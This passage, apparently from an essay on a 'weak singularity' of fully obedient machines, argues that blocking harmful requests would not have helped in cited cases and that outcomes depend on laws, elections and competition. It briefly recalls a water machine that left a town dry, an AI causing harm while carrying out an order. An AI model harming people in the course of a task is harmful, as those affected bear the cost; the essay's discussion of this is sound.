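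Preventing harmful requests would not help the dispatchers in any case, because no one made a harmful request. Their story counts against step 3, as did the water machine that left a town dry, but here no single order was badly worded. A weak singularity in which every machine obeys could still turn out well, and Altman may be right that most people would find it manageable. The outcome will depend on laws, elections and competition between companies and states, and knowing that the machines lack motives does not help us predict those.
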